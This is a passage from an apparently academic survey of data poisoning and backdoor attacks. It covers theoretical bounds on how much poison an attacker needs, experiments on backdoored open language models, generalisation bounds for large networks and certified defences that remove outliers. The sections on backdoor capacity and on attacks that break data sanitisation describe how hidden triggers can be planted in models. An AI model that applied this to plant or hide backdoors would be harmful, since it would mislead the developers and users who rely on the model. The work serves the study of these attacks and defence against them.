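apart from a logarithmic factor that ERM may require. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The proof applies the theorems for honest samples twice. The clean examples are independent draws from P, and the poisoned ones are independent draws from Q. ERM returns a model with no errors on either set, so the model has a low risk under both distributions.

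If the capacity is zero, no attack can succeed. Suppose that one did, for any desired accuracy. The triggered inputs must then have probability zero under P, because otherwise a model that mislabelled nearly all of them could not be arbitrarily accurate on genuine data. The backdoored model therefore agrees with the correct rule on genuine data but gives triggered inputs the opposite label. This means the class contains a model for each label of the triggered inputs, so the capacity is at least 1.

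Zero capacity protects less in practice than this suggests. If the phrase occurs in one genuine message in 100,000, a backdoor that uses it fails Manoj and Blum's conditions, because it makes the filter misclassify some genuine mail. But the backdoor would lower the filter's accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, which the company would never notice.

Linear rules can have a large capacity or none. If a filter scores 100,000 words and genuine mail uses only 60,000 of them, the capacity is at least 40,000. The capacity is zero if each message has two numerical features, genuine messages are spread over a whole disc, and the boundary between the labels is a straight line through its centre. Any two such lines give different labels in a pair of wedges, which contain genuine messages. A rule that matches the correct one on all genuine mail must therefore match it everywhere in the disc,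 so the attacker has no labels to choose there.

Capacity can also be positive where genuine data cover every possible input. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct rule changes label once, and the class contains all rules that change label up to 21 times. Mislabelling a single point takes two extra changes, so the class can memorise at least ten points, each of which has probability zero. The spare capacity here comes from using a richer class than the problem needs. Neural networks may have a lot of spare capacity, since they can fit random labels, but Manoj and Blum did not calculate the capacity of any network.

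### Poison count and poison rate

The formula for the poison count does not include the number of clean examples. For a finite class, ln|H| replaces d in the honest-sample bound. With 2²⁰ filters (about a million), δ = 0.05 and 200 poisoned messages, a is (13.86 + 3.00)/200, or about 8.4 per cent. So with probability at least 95 per cent, any filter that fits all the poisoned messages lets through at least 91.6 per cent of spam with the phrase. The attacker has the same guarantee whether those 200 messages are 2 per cent of a training set of 10,000 or 0.02 per cent of a set of a million. More clean data would make the filter more accurate on genuine mail without weakening the backdoor.

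This depends on the trigger being absent from genuine mail. Suppose instead that spam with the phrase makes up one in 10,000 genuine messages, and that the filter has to treat all messages with the phrase alike. A set of a million then contains about 100 correctly labelled examples of such spam, and 200 poisoned messages outnumber them. A set of ten million contains about 1,000, so ERM fits the genuine labels. The attacker now has to poison a certain fraction of the set, so more data helps against a fixed number of poisoned messages.

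The argument also requires training to reach zero errors. In a training set of a million messages, misclassifying all 200 poisoned ones adds only 0.02 percentage points to the training error, so a method that stops slightly short of the minimum might not learn the backdoor.

For large networks, the formula is too loose to predict how much poison an attacker needs. A network with a billion weights typically has a VC dimension of at least about a billion, so the formula would give a figure in the billions of poisoned examples, although far fewer might be enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters for language models.

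### Margins, robust training and filtering

A learner with some prior knowledge can sometimes detect the poison. Suppose that a linear rule separates genuine spam from legitimate mail, and that every genuine message is at least a distance γ from the boundary. The learner looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A trigger that moves a message by at most γ can change its score by at most 1, but the backdoor needs a change of at least 2 to move a message from spam to legitimate. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no permitted weights can fit them all, so the training loss stays above zero. In real mail, some labels are wrong anyway, so a small positive loss would not be evidence of poisoning.

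A more general method uses a robust loss, which counts an error on a training example if any allowed patch would make the model misclassify it. To keep this loss low, a model must label genuine spam as "spam" even with the phrase added, but to fit the poison it must label such messages "legitimate". If there is a lot of poison, every model has a high robust loss, and the learner can reject the dataset. If the lowest robust loss is small, the model that attains it is also reliable on triggered inputs. In trials on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Manoj and Blum found that the robust training loss rose with the poison rate, and that models with a low robust training loss also had a low robust test loss. The method works only against triggers that the learner included in the allowed patches.

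Manoj and Blum also proved that, in this setting, removing poison from the data and learning a robust model are nearly equivalent problems. For poison rates up to one third, if a method removes enough poison and keeps nearly all the clean examples, minimising the robust loss on the remainder gives a robust model. Conversely, a robust model disagrees with the false labels on the poison, so a developer can use it to decide which examples to discard. This direction requires a poison rate of at most one sixth and a learning method that tolerates twice the actual rate. The equivalence concerns the amount of data needed, and extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently.

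### Clean error after training on poisoned data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, studied an attacker who leaves every label correct. The attacker adds a trigger to a share α of the training examples that already have the target label. For neural networks of a given width and depth, with high probability

true risk ≤ [(4−2α)/(1−α)] · (error on the poisoned training set) + O(1/√n)

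The factor in front of the training error is 4 when α is close to zero, 6 when α is 0.5 and 22 when α is 0.9. If a tenth of all examples have the target label, α = 0.5 corresponds to a poison rate of only 5 per cent.

This attacker alters genuine examples instead of adding new ones, so the mixture inequality does not apply directly. But every genuine example still occurs under P′ with at least 1−α times its original probability, so R(f) ≤ R′(f)/(1−α). In their proof, Yu and colleagues pick out a subset of the finite training set that is still a random sample from P and apply an ordinary generalisation bound to it.

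The last term hides a dependence on the size of the network. With two labels, a width of 1,000, a depth of 10 and 10,000 examples, the expression is about 140 before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore shows how the error behaves as the number of examples grows, but gives no usable number for a network of this size.

A model with a small true risk can still have a working backdoor because, as before, genuine examples do not carry the trigger. In a clean-label attack, however, fitting the training data does not guarantee that the backdoor works. The trigger appears only on training examples whose correct label is the target label, so the network could fit them all and still classify other triggered inputs correctly. To bound the backdoor's failure rate, Yu and colleagues had to assume three further conditions on the trigger, including that it looks similar on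 inputs with different labels.

The main term in this second bound is the average log loss on the poisoned training set, divided by α. So when the conditions hold, a close fit to the training data can guarantee both high accuracy and an effective backdoor. The bound also includes a measure of the network's complexity, again divided by α. If that measure shrinks as 1/√n, the guarantee requires the number of poisoned examples to grow faster than √n. Manoj and Blum's theorem doesn't require this, but it assumes false labels and a perfect fit.

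### An attacker who knows the test input

In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the training set and one test input before replacing up to a fraction ε of the examples. The attacker can therefore prepare a different training set for each test input, whereas an attacker who wants to raise the average error must use one training set for all of them.

Suppose mail comes equally from 100 senders, and the filter can label each sender's mail independently, so the VC dimension is 100. A training set of 10,000 messages contains 100 from each sender, all correctly labelled. An attacker who flips the labels on 51 messages from one sender makes ERM mislabel that sender's mail. If they have to choose the sender in advance, they affect 1 per cent of mail, which is within the limit of 2ε for average error. If they know which message will arrive next, they can target its sender, so every message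 is vulnerable at a poison rate of 0.51 per cent.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that when the class contains the correct rule, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of order dε. It can't be lower because genuine mail may include about d kinds of message, each making up a share of order ε. The attacker has enough poison to mislead the learner about any one kind, and together the kinds make up a share of order dε.

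Their method for reaching this limit splits the training set into about 7εn parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 messages and ε = 0.1 per cent, it uses 70 parts of about 143 messages each, so the attacker's ten replacements can affect at most ten votes. More parts would leave each model with too little data to be accurate, and fewer would let the attacker corrupt a larger share of the votes. ERM on the whole dataset lacks this protection, because one altered example can switch its choice between two models that disagree on many inputs.

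For rich classes the worst-case guarantee is very weak. A filter that scores 100,000 words has a VC dimension of 100,001, so even with a constant factor of 1, dε would reach 100 per cent at a poison rate of about one in 100,000. According to Hanneke and colleagues, *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) had already shown that a learnable class remains learnable if the poison rate tends to zero as the dataset grows.

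### Noisy labels and the value of randomness

ERM does much worse against this attacker when the inputs do not determine the labels. Suppose that half of all users mark a newsletter as spam. Among 10,000 labelled copies, the number of "spam" labels is nearly always within 150 of 5,000, so an attacker who can change slightly more than 150 labels can almost always choose the majority label. The attacker looks at the label the next user will give and makes the opposite label the majority. ERM predicts the majority label, so it is wrong almost every time, while any fixed answer would be wrong only half the time.

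Hanneke and colleagues proved that a similar attack can force any deterministic learner's error to about twice that of the best model in the class. Their voting method still keeps the error below a constant multiple of the best model's error plus a term of order dε.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomised learners can do better. Up to logarithmic factors, the lowest excess risk a learner can guarantee is of the order of √(dε). The paper's learner selects a model at random, and each model's probability of selection falls exponentially with its number of training errors. A few altered labels change these probabilities only slightly, but they can completely change which model ERM chooses. In the newsletter example, √ε is about 0.12, which suggests an excess risk of roughly 12 percentage points instead of 50 if the omitted factors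 are close to 1.

The newsletter example also shows why no learner can do better when d = 1. Let p be the true share of users who call the newsletter spam. A learner with low excess risk on clean data must nearly always answer "spam" when p is about √ε above one half, and almost never when p is that far below. Its probability of answering "spam" therefore rises from near 0 to near 1 as p increases by about 2√ε. The attacker can shift the apparent share by ε in either direction. About 1/√ε intervals of width 2ε fit into the range where the probability rises, so the probability changes by an amount of order √ε across at least one of them. If p lies in that interval, the attacker can exploit the change.

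Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, if P doesn't depend on the learner's random numbers, any guarantee achievable against an attacker who cannot see those numbers is also achievable against one who can.

### Attacks with correctly labelled examples

Blum, Hanneke, Qian and Shao (*Robust learning under clean-label attack*, 2021) considered an attacker who knows the training set and the test input and can add any number of examples, but only correctly labelled ones. They proved positive and negative results about what is learnable under such attacks.

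An attacker can make a spam filter block legitimate mail by adding a correctly labelled message to its training data. Suppose that each message has a single score, that messages scoring 5 or more are spam, and that the learner puts its cut-off midway between the highest-scoring legitimate message, at 4, and the lowest-scoring spam, at 6.2. The cut-off is then 5.1, and a legitimate message scoring 4.8 gets through. If the attacker adds a spam message scoring exactly 5, the cut-off moves to 4.5 and the filter blocks the legitimate message. This attack can affect only messages with scores between 4 and 6.2, and that gap usually narrows as the company collects more mail.

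Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a general result for attackers who replace examples. Let p be the probability, over random clean training sets, that a learner gets a particular input wrong. To raise this probability to at least 1−q, an attacker needs to replace at most

√[n · ln(1/(pq))]

examples with other correctly labelled ones. With p and q both 1 per cent, this is about 303 of 10,000 examples, or 3 per cent, and about 3,035 of a million, or 0.3 per cent. Even if p is only one in a billion, about 503 of 10,000 are enough.

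The proof uses concentration of measure, the tendency of large independent samples to lie close to any set of samples that is not too improbable. For example, 10,000 fair coin tosses give at least 5,117 heads in only about 1 per cent of cases, but in 99 per cent of cases, turning over at most 233 coins would reach that number. Similarly, a typical training set differs in relatively few examples from one on which the learner gets the chosen input wrong.

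The theorem assumes a deterministic learner, independent examples and an attacker who sees the whole training set and the test input. It also requires p to be greater than zero, since otherwise there is no correctly labelled training set for the attacker to aim for. It shows that a suitable replacement exists but gives no practical way to find it. The search could require retraining the model on an enormous number of candidate datasets.

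The result is consistent with the guarantee for voting, because when many models trained on separate data vote, p is extremely small for most inputs, and the formula then allows the attacker far more than √n replacements.

### How many samples a defender needs

A backdoor can respond to a family of inputs, such as all text in a certain style, so blocking individual triggers may not stop an attacker who can generate new ones. An effective defence then has to recover the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asked whether an attacker could make this rule work like a digital signature, which its owner can easily produce but nobody else can forge.

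Kaneko proved that this is impossible if information about the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned data. Training the model and then checking whether the backdoor fires on a new input is a way of learning the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate copy of the rule. For the same reason, efficient poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can influence the model only through the labels or by appearing in the input, where the defender can read it.

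Kaneko tested this on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule fired if the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and fired if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows how well the attacker's model and the defender's copy separated new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

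| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly under the second rule, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning anything that carried over to new inputs.

In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if the input contained every string in a chosen set of up to ten. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 5 per cent error. Their medians never differed by more than one step on a scale from 30 to 10,000, with each step roughly threefold. Kaneko then withheld the labels from the attacker's rule. The defender instead used an existing method to search the model for likely triggers and labelled inputs from the model's responses. This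 took no extra examples for one or two strings and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5 per cent error within 10,000 examples.

The defender's main obstacle is therefore finding representative triggers. A company that could pick out the 200 poisoned messages in its training set could delete them and retrain. The theorem also assumes full access to the model, and it does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness used in training or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. Known cryptographic backdoors use methods other than the labels of poisoned data.

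## Generalisation bounds calculated for real networks

Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, in which case VC theory gives no useful bound on their error. Since 2017, researchers have calculated useful bounds for such networks, including language models with billions of weights. Most of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomised version of the trained network.

### Networks that fit random labels

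The number of weights might overstate what a network can learn in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. They kept the training settings the same. Training succeeded even with random labels, which contain no pattern to learn, and took only a few times longer. The table shows the results without weight penalties or other explicit measures against overfitting.

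| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

A larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of k numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

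The generalisation gap of the Inception network is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A VC bound depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples, so it gives the same margin in both cases. That margin must be at least 90 points to be valid for random labels, so it is useless for the network trained on true labels. Rademacher bounds fail for essentially the same reason. Uniform stability also fails, because its parameter β is a worst case over all datasets, including those with random labels.

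*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the classical account cannot be saved by supposing that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class and that this effective class is simple. If it were, the networks could not have fitted random labels, and their training error on those labels would have been high. Explicit measures against overfitting also explain little. Removing both the weight penalty and the random cropping of images lowered the Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.1 to 85.8 per cent.

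### Where uniform convergence fails

Many later bounds replaced the number of weights with measures of the weights' size, such as how far they had moved from their initial values. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) found that these measures grow with the training set. In one experiment on handwritten digits, ten times as much data cut the test error by more than half but multiplied two leading bounds by almost five. The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

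Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that uniform convergence itself can fail, even if the class contains only the accurate models that training actually produces. In their simplest example, each input to a linear classifier has a part that indicates the label and a part made up of D random numbers, where D is much larger than n. After one pass of gradient descent, the informative part adds 4 to an example's score in the direction of the correct label. On a training example, the random part adds about 32 in the same direction, because the classifier has stored that example's noise. On a new example, the random part adds an amount close to zero. If D is 1,000 times n, this amount has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier errs on about one new example in 25,000.

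Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set while keeping the labels changes each score to 4 − 32 = −28 in the direction of the correct label, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed dataset is as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a share δ of possible datasets, but the excluded datasets must be the same for every model. For δ up to one quarter, some dataset and its reversed version both remain. The model trained on one of them has a true risk near zero but an error of 100 per cent on the other, so the margin has to be close to 100 percentage points.

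Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. They placed two classes of points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to separate them. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

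These results apply to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true risk in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that standard PAC-Bayes bounds, described below, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. They did not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit weight penalty.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that the theory can be applied to a surrogate, a related model that is easier to analyse. In the linear example, deleting the weights on the noise gives a surrogate that is always right and belongs to a very small class. The original classifier disagrees with this surrogate on only one new input in 25,000, so it must be accurate too. A second reply, *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021), analyses the trained model directly.

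### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound for finite classes divides δ equally among the models. Unequal shares work too, as long as the learner fixes them before seeing the data and they add up to no more than 1. If π(f) is the share for model f, then with probability at least 1−δ every model satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √[(ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

The distribution π is called the prior. A model has a small margin if the prior gives it a high probability. The bound holds even if the prior is incorrect, but a poor prior makes the bound loose.

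Network weights can take a continuous range of values, so a typical prior gives any one setting of the weights a probability of zero. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore apply to a distribution ρ over networks. The prediction for each new input uses a new set of weights drawn from ρ. The learner may choose ρ after seeing the data, for instance by adding random noise to the trained weights.

The penalty for moving away from the prior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), the average of ln(ρ/π) over networks drawn from ρ. Let r̂ be the average training error of those networks and r their average true risk. With probability at least 1−δ, for every ρ,

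kl(r̂‖r) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)]/(n−1)

where kl(a‖b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1−a) · ln((1−a)/(1−b)). The limit on the true risk is the largest r that satisfies the inequality. A simpler but looser version is

r ≤ r̂ + √{[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)]/(2(n−1))}

The penalty depends on how precisely the data determine each weight. Suppose the prior and ρ are bell curves with the same centre. A weight that tolerates as much noise as the prior contains adds nothing to the divergence, and one that tolerates only a tenth as much adds about 1.8. A network with many weights can therefore have a small penalty if most of them can vary freely without causing errors.

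Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain what they believed were the first informative bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. They trained their networks on 55,000 images to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They centred the prior on the random initial weights. After ordinary training, they adjusted the weights and the amount of noise to minimise the bound.

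One network had 471,000 weights and a divergence of 5,144. With δ = 0.025, the right-hand side of the inequality is (5,144 + 14.6)/54,999, or about 0.094. The noisy network's training error was 2.8 per cent, so the largest true risk that satisfies the inequality is 16.1 per cent. The simpler version gives 24.5 per cent. The noisy network's test error was 3.4 per cent, and the original network's was 1.8 per cent.

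The upper limits on error for six networks trained on true labels ranged from 16 to 22 per cent, even though the largest had 2.4 million weights. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the limit exceeded 100 per cent. PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore distinguish between training on true and random labels, the two cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They were much worse for estimating error than a test set of 10,000 held-out images, which gave a limit of around 3 per cent.

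### Bounds from compression

A distribution ρ that always returns the same model f has a divergence of ln(1/π(f)) from the prior. If the prior favours models that fit into short files, a compressed network therefore has a small penalty. For a file of C bits in a format chosen in advance, ln(1/π(f)) is at most about C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C, so

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √[(C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that fits into 1,000 bits has a margin of 8 percentage points. Storing 471,000 weights at 32 bits each takes about 15 million bits, which gives a margin of about 970 points. To get a useful bound, the developer has to compress the network heavily without adding many training errors. The bound applies to the compressed network.

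Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a surrogate to obtain a bound for the original. If f is the trained network and h a surrogate with a good guarantee, then

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr(f and h disagree)

Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate the rate of disagreement, if neither model was trained on them. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 5 per cent of inputs and the two models disagree on at most 3 per cent, the original is wrong on at most 8 per cent. Bazinet and colleagues calculated such bounds for image classifiers and for two language models that classify product reviews, without changing the networks or how they were trained. A labelled test set would give a bound more directly, but labels usually cost more than unlabelled data.

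### Bounds for language models

To cap the log loss, researchers commonly mix the model's predictions with random guessing. If a tenth of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 possible tokens, every token gets at least one chance in 500,000, and no token can cost more than about 19 bits. (The log loss in bits uses logarithms to base 2, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit.)

The first informative bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because there were so few documents, the bounds were informative only for versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token as an example. Successive tokens are not independent, so the proof compares the loss on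 each token with its expected value given the preceding text, and uses Azuma's inequality to bound the sum of these differences.

Lotfi and colleagues bound the average loss if every context in the training text stayed the same and only the next token were drawn again. The bound does not cover new contexts. They argue that this average is still meaningful because many different tokens could follow most contexts. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a correlation of 98 per cent with accuracy on other tasks, though larger models would tend to do better on both measures anyway.

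The bounds in the table are for models whose weights have been rounded. For LLaMA2, a family of open models from Meta, rounding leaves about two bits per weight.

| Model | Limit on log loss (bits per token) | Log loss of random guessing | Limit on error of the top guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
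| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

Larger models have worse limits here because their files are longer. Lotfi and colleagues measured the loss of the LLaMA2 models on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At exactly two bits per weight, the compression formula gives a margin on the top-guess error of about 6 points for the smaller model and 20 points for the larger one. Their errors on the data would then be roughly 41 and 38 per cent, so the larger model has the weaker guarantee even though it makes fewer errors.

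These bounds also penalise memorisation. Lotfi and colleagues calculated them for simple models that store how often each token followed the previous few. The bound rose from 10.5 bits with one preceding token to 15.3 with two and 22.4 with four, because the frequency tables grew quickly. For a small GPT-2, the bound fell from 11.1 bits with one preceding token to 7.6 with 1,024.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The main term is now proportional to the complexity (the length of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens) instead of its square root. They consider models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gets the lowest loss from a fixed computing budget. If such a model is compressed to three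 bits per weight, its complexity is about 1/9.

The limit is then typically about 1.8 above a training loss of about 2, in natural-log units. Random guessing gives a loss of about 11. The limit applies to a version of the model with rounded weights and smoothed predictions, and again only to contexts from the training text. Finzi and colleagues calculated it for Pythia, a family of open models, with weights rounded to four bits. The limit improved as the models grew, because the loss varied less and rounding degraded the models less.

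They also used the fall in a model's loss during training to estimate how much information the model absorbs. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, while the amount of training text grew in direct proportion to the number of weights, so complexity relative to the amount of text should fall as models get larger. For the Pythia models, this method gave worse bounds than counting bits, but extrapolation suggests that it would start to give better ones at about 20 to 30 billion weights.

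A more recent approach has given weaker bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a network's complexity by its number of active features instead of its number of weights. The networks in its main results have between about 16,000 and 24,000 active features. For the small GPT-2, the bound on the loss is 14.84 bits, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 bits and 15.62 bits for random guessing. For Gemma-2B, an open model from Google, the bound is 13.60 bits and the measured loss is 6.43 bits.

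### Accuracy after fine-tuning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) came much closer to measured performance by bounding only what a model learns in its final stage of training. In this stage, the model answers problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes correct answers more likely. The researchers started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. If developers fix the base model before they draw the training problems, it can be part of the prior, and only the later changes to its weights count towards the length of the file.

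To keep those changes small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher model in the usual way. They then trained a student with far fewer adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. In mathematics, they had 456,285 problems, and the penalty for limited data was 7 to 8 points. By the compression formula, a penalty of that size with that many problems corresponds to a file of less than one kilobyte.

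The bound gives a minimum accuracy on new problems from the same distribution. It applies to the compressed student, which was trained to imitate the teacher and kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the bound was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. Without a separate student, the bounds were 15 per cent lower on average.

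The guarantee holds only if the base model is independent of the training problems. Several of the datasets are public, and Qwen's developers may have included some of the same problems in its earlier training. If so, the prior was not fixed independently of those problems. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that models hundreds of times larger can be compressed this strongly without losing accuracy.

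### Tight bounds on poisoned data

Each of these bounds applies to the distribution that supplied the data. If the examples are independent draws from a poisoned mixture, the bound limits the average error on the mixture. It therefore also limits the average error on genuine inputs, since R(f) is at most R′(f)/(1−ε). At a poison rate of 1 per cent, Dziugaite and Roy's limit of 16.1 per cent would rise only to 16.3 per cent. But the bound does not limit the error on inputs with a trigger, which may never occur in genuine data.

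Learning a backdoor can improve the bound. Suppose a compressed classifier takes 1,000 bits and 1 per cent of its 55,000 training examples are poison with false labels. If 100 more bits are enough to encode the backdoor, they raise the margin that the bound adds to the training error by about 0.4 percentage points, while fitting the poison lowers the training error by up to 1 point. A developer who chose the model with the best bound would then choose the one with the backdoor.

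A similar problem arises with the bounds for language models. The attacker may have written nearly all the training data that follows contexts containing the trigger. Drawing the next token again in such a context would then usually give another token the attacker chose, so a model that has learned to produce the attacker's text has a lower expected loss.

If the attacker chooses the poison after seeing the clean examples, the training examples are no longer independent draws, and the bound may not hold even for the mixture. Certificates against tampering avoid this problem by limiting how much a stated number of changed examples can alter the model's output.

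## Guarantees calculated against poisoning

A certificate against poisoning is a proven limit on what an attacker can achieve with a stated budget, such as 100 added examples. It covers every attack within that budget, including attacks nobody has tried. Some certificates limit a model's average error, and others guarantee that its prediction on a particular input would stay the same.

### The attacker and the guarantee

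The budget may allow the attacker to add, remove or replace examples, or only to alter them slightly. A certificate for one kind of attacker may not hold for another. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole training set and the learning method, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping either secret.

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) call a prediction certified stable if no permitted tampering with the training data could change it, and certified correct if it is also right. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are certified correct.

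A certificate for a single prediction can cover an input that contains a trigger, but a limit on average error cannot. Suppose a message contains the unusual phrase, and the filter's prediction on it has a certificate for 100 changed training examples. Then a backdoor made from 100 poisoned messages cannot have caused that prediction, although the prediction may be wrong for another reason.

### Removing outliers before ERM

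In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated limits on the average error of a linear classifier trained by removing outliers and then minimising the hinge loss. They assumed an attacker who sees the clean training set and adds poisoned examples numbering a fraction ε of its size.

Let F be the set of all examples that the cleaning step would accept. For any model f, define

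U(f) = (average loss of f on the clean examples) + ε · (highest loss of f on any example in F)

The learner selects the model with the lowest total loss on the clean examples and the accepted poison, so that model's total is no higher than f's. The poison can add at most the second term to f's total. Since losses are never negative, the selected model's average loss on the clean examples is at most U(f). This holds for every f, so the best certificate comes from the model with the lowest U. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so U also limits the selected model's error rate on the clean examples.

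The one-word filter shows why the cleaning step matters. Every genuine message is spam and contains the word once, and the attacker adds 3 per cent poison. If the cleaning step rejects any message that contains the word more than once, a weight of w = 1 gives no loss on the clean messages and a loss of at most 2 on each poisoned message that is accepted. U is then 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, so the trained filter misclassifies at most 6 per cent of the genuine training messages. If messages may contain the word up to 200 times, the lowest possible U is 1.03, at w = 0, and the certificate guarantees nothing because the bound is above 100 per cent.

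The method assumes that training error is close to true risk, because the calculation bounds only the loss on the training examples. It also assumes that the cleaning step leaves the genuine data largely intact, because the calculation treats the learner as if it kept all the clean examples. Steinhardt and colleagues needed the clean dataset to compute U, so they recommend the method for assessing a defence in advance, not for guaranteeing the performance of a model in use.

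The first experiments used a cleaning step that is given the true centre of each class and removes examples too far from it. Two image datasets were resistant to poisoning. Even with poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data, no attack tried raised the error above 4 per cent, and the certified limits were 7 per cent for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10 per cent for Dogfish. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, 3 per cent poison raised the test error from 12 to 23 per cent. Those reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the label, so an attacker has many ways to influence the classifier without placing examples far from the centre.

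The rise of 11 points is consistent with the limit of about 3 points because that limit applies to minimising the 0–1 loss, and the classifier minimised the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. The rise would mean about 2,750 extra errors in 25,000 reviews, or nearly four for each of the 750 poisoned reviews. Minimising the 0–1 loss allows at most one extra error per poisoned review.

In practice, a cleaning step has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets against up to 5 per cent poison. But at 30 per cent, an attack that shifted the estimated centres raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40 per cent.

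Practical data cleaning has since fared worse. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common ways of removing anomalous examples against attacks designed to evade them. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the test error from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB. The same defences had stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, so their success against known attacks was a poor guide to how well they would withstand new ones.

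### Robust estimation

Removing examples far from the centre works badly when each example consists of many numbers. Suppose each example has 10,000 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. A typical genuine example is then about 100 units from the centre, because the small deviations in all the features add up. Suppose also that 1 per cent of examples are poison, all 100 units away in the same direction. They are no further out than the genuine ones, but they move the mean by one unit.

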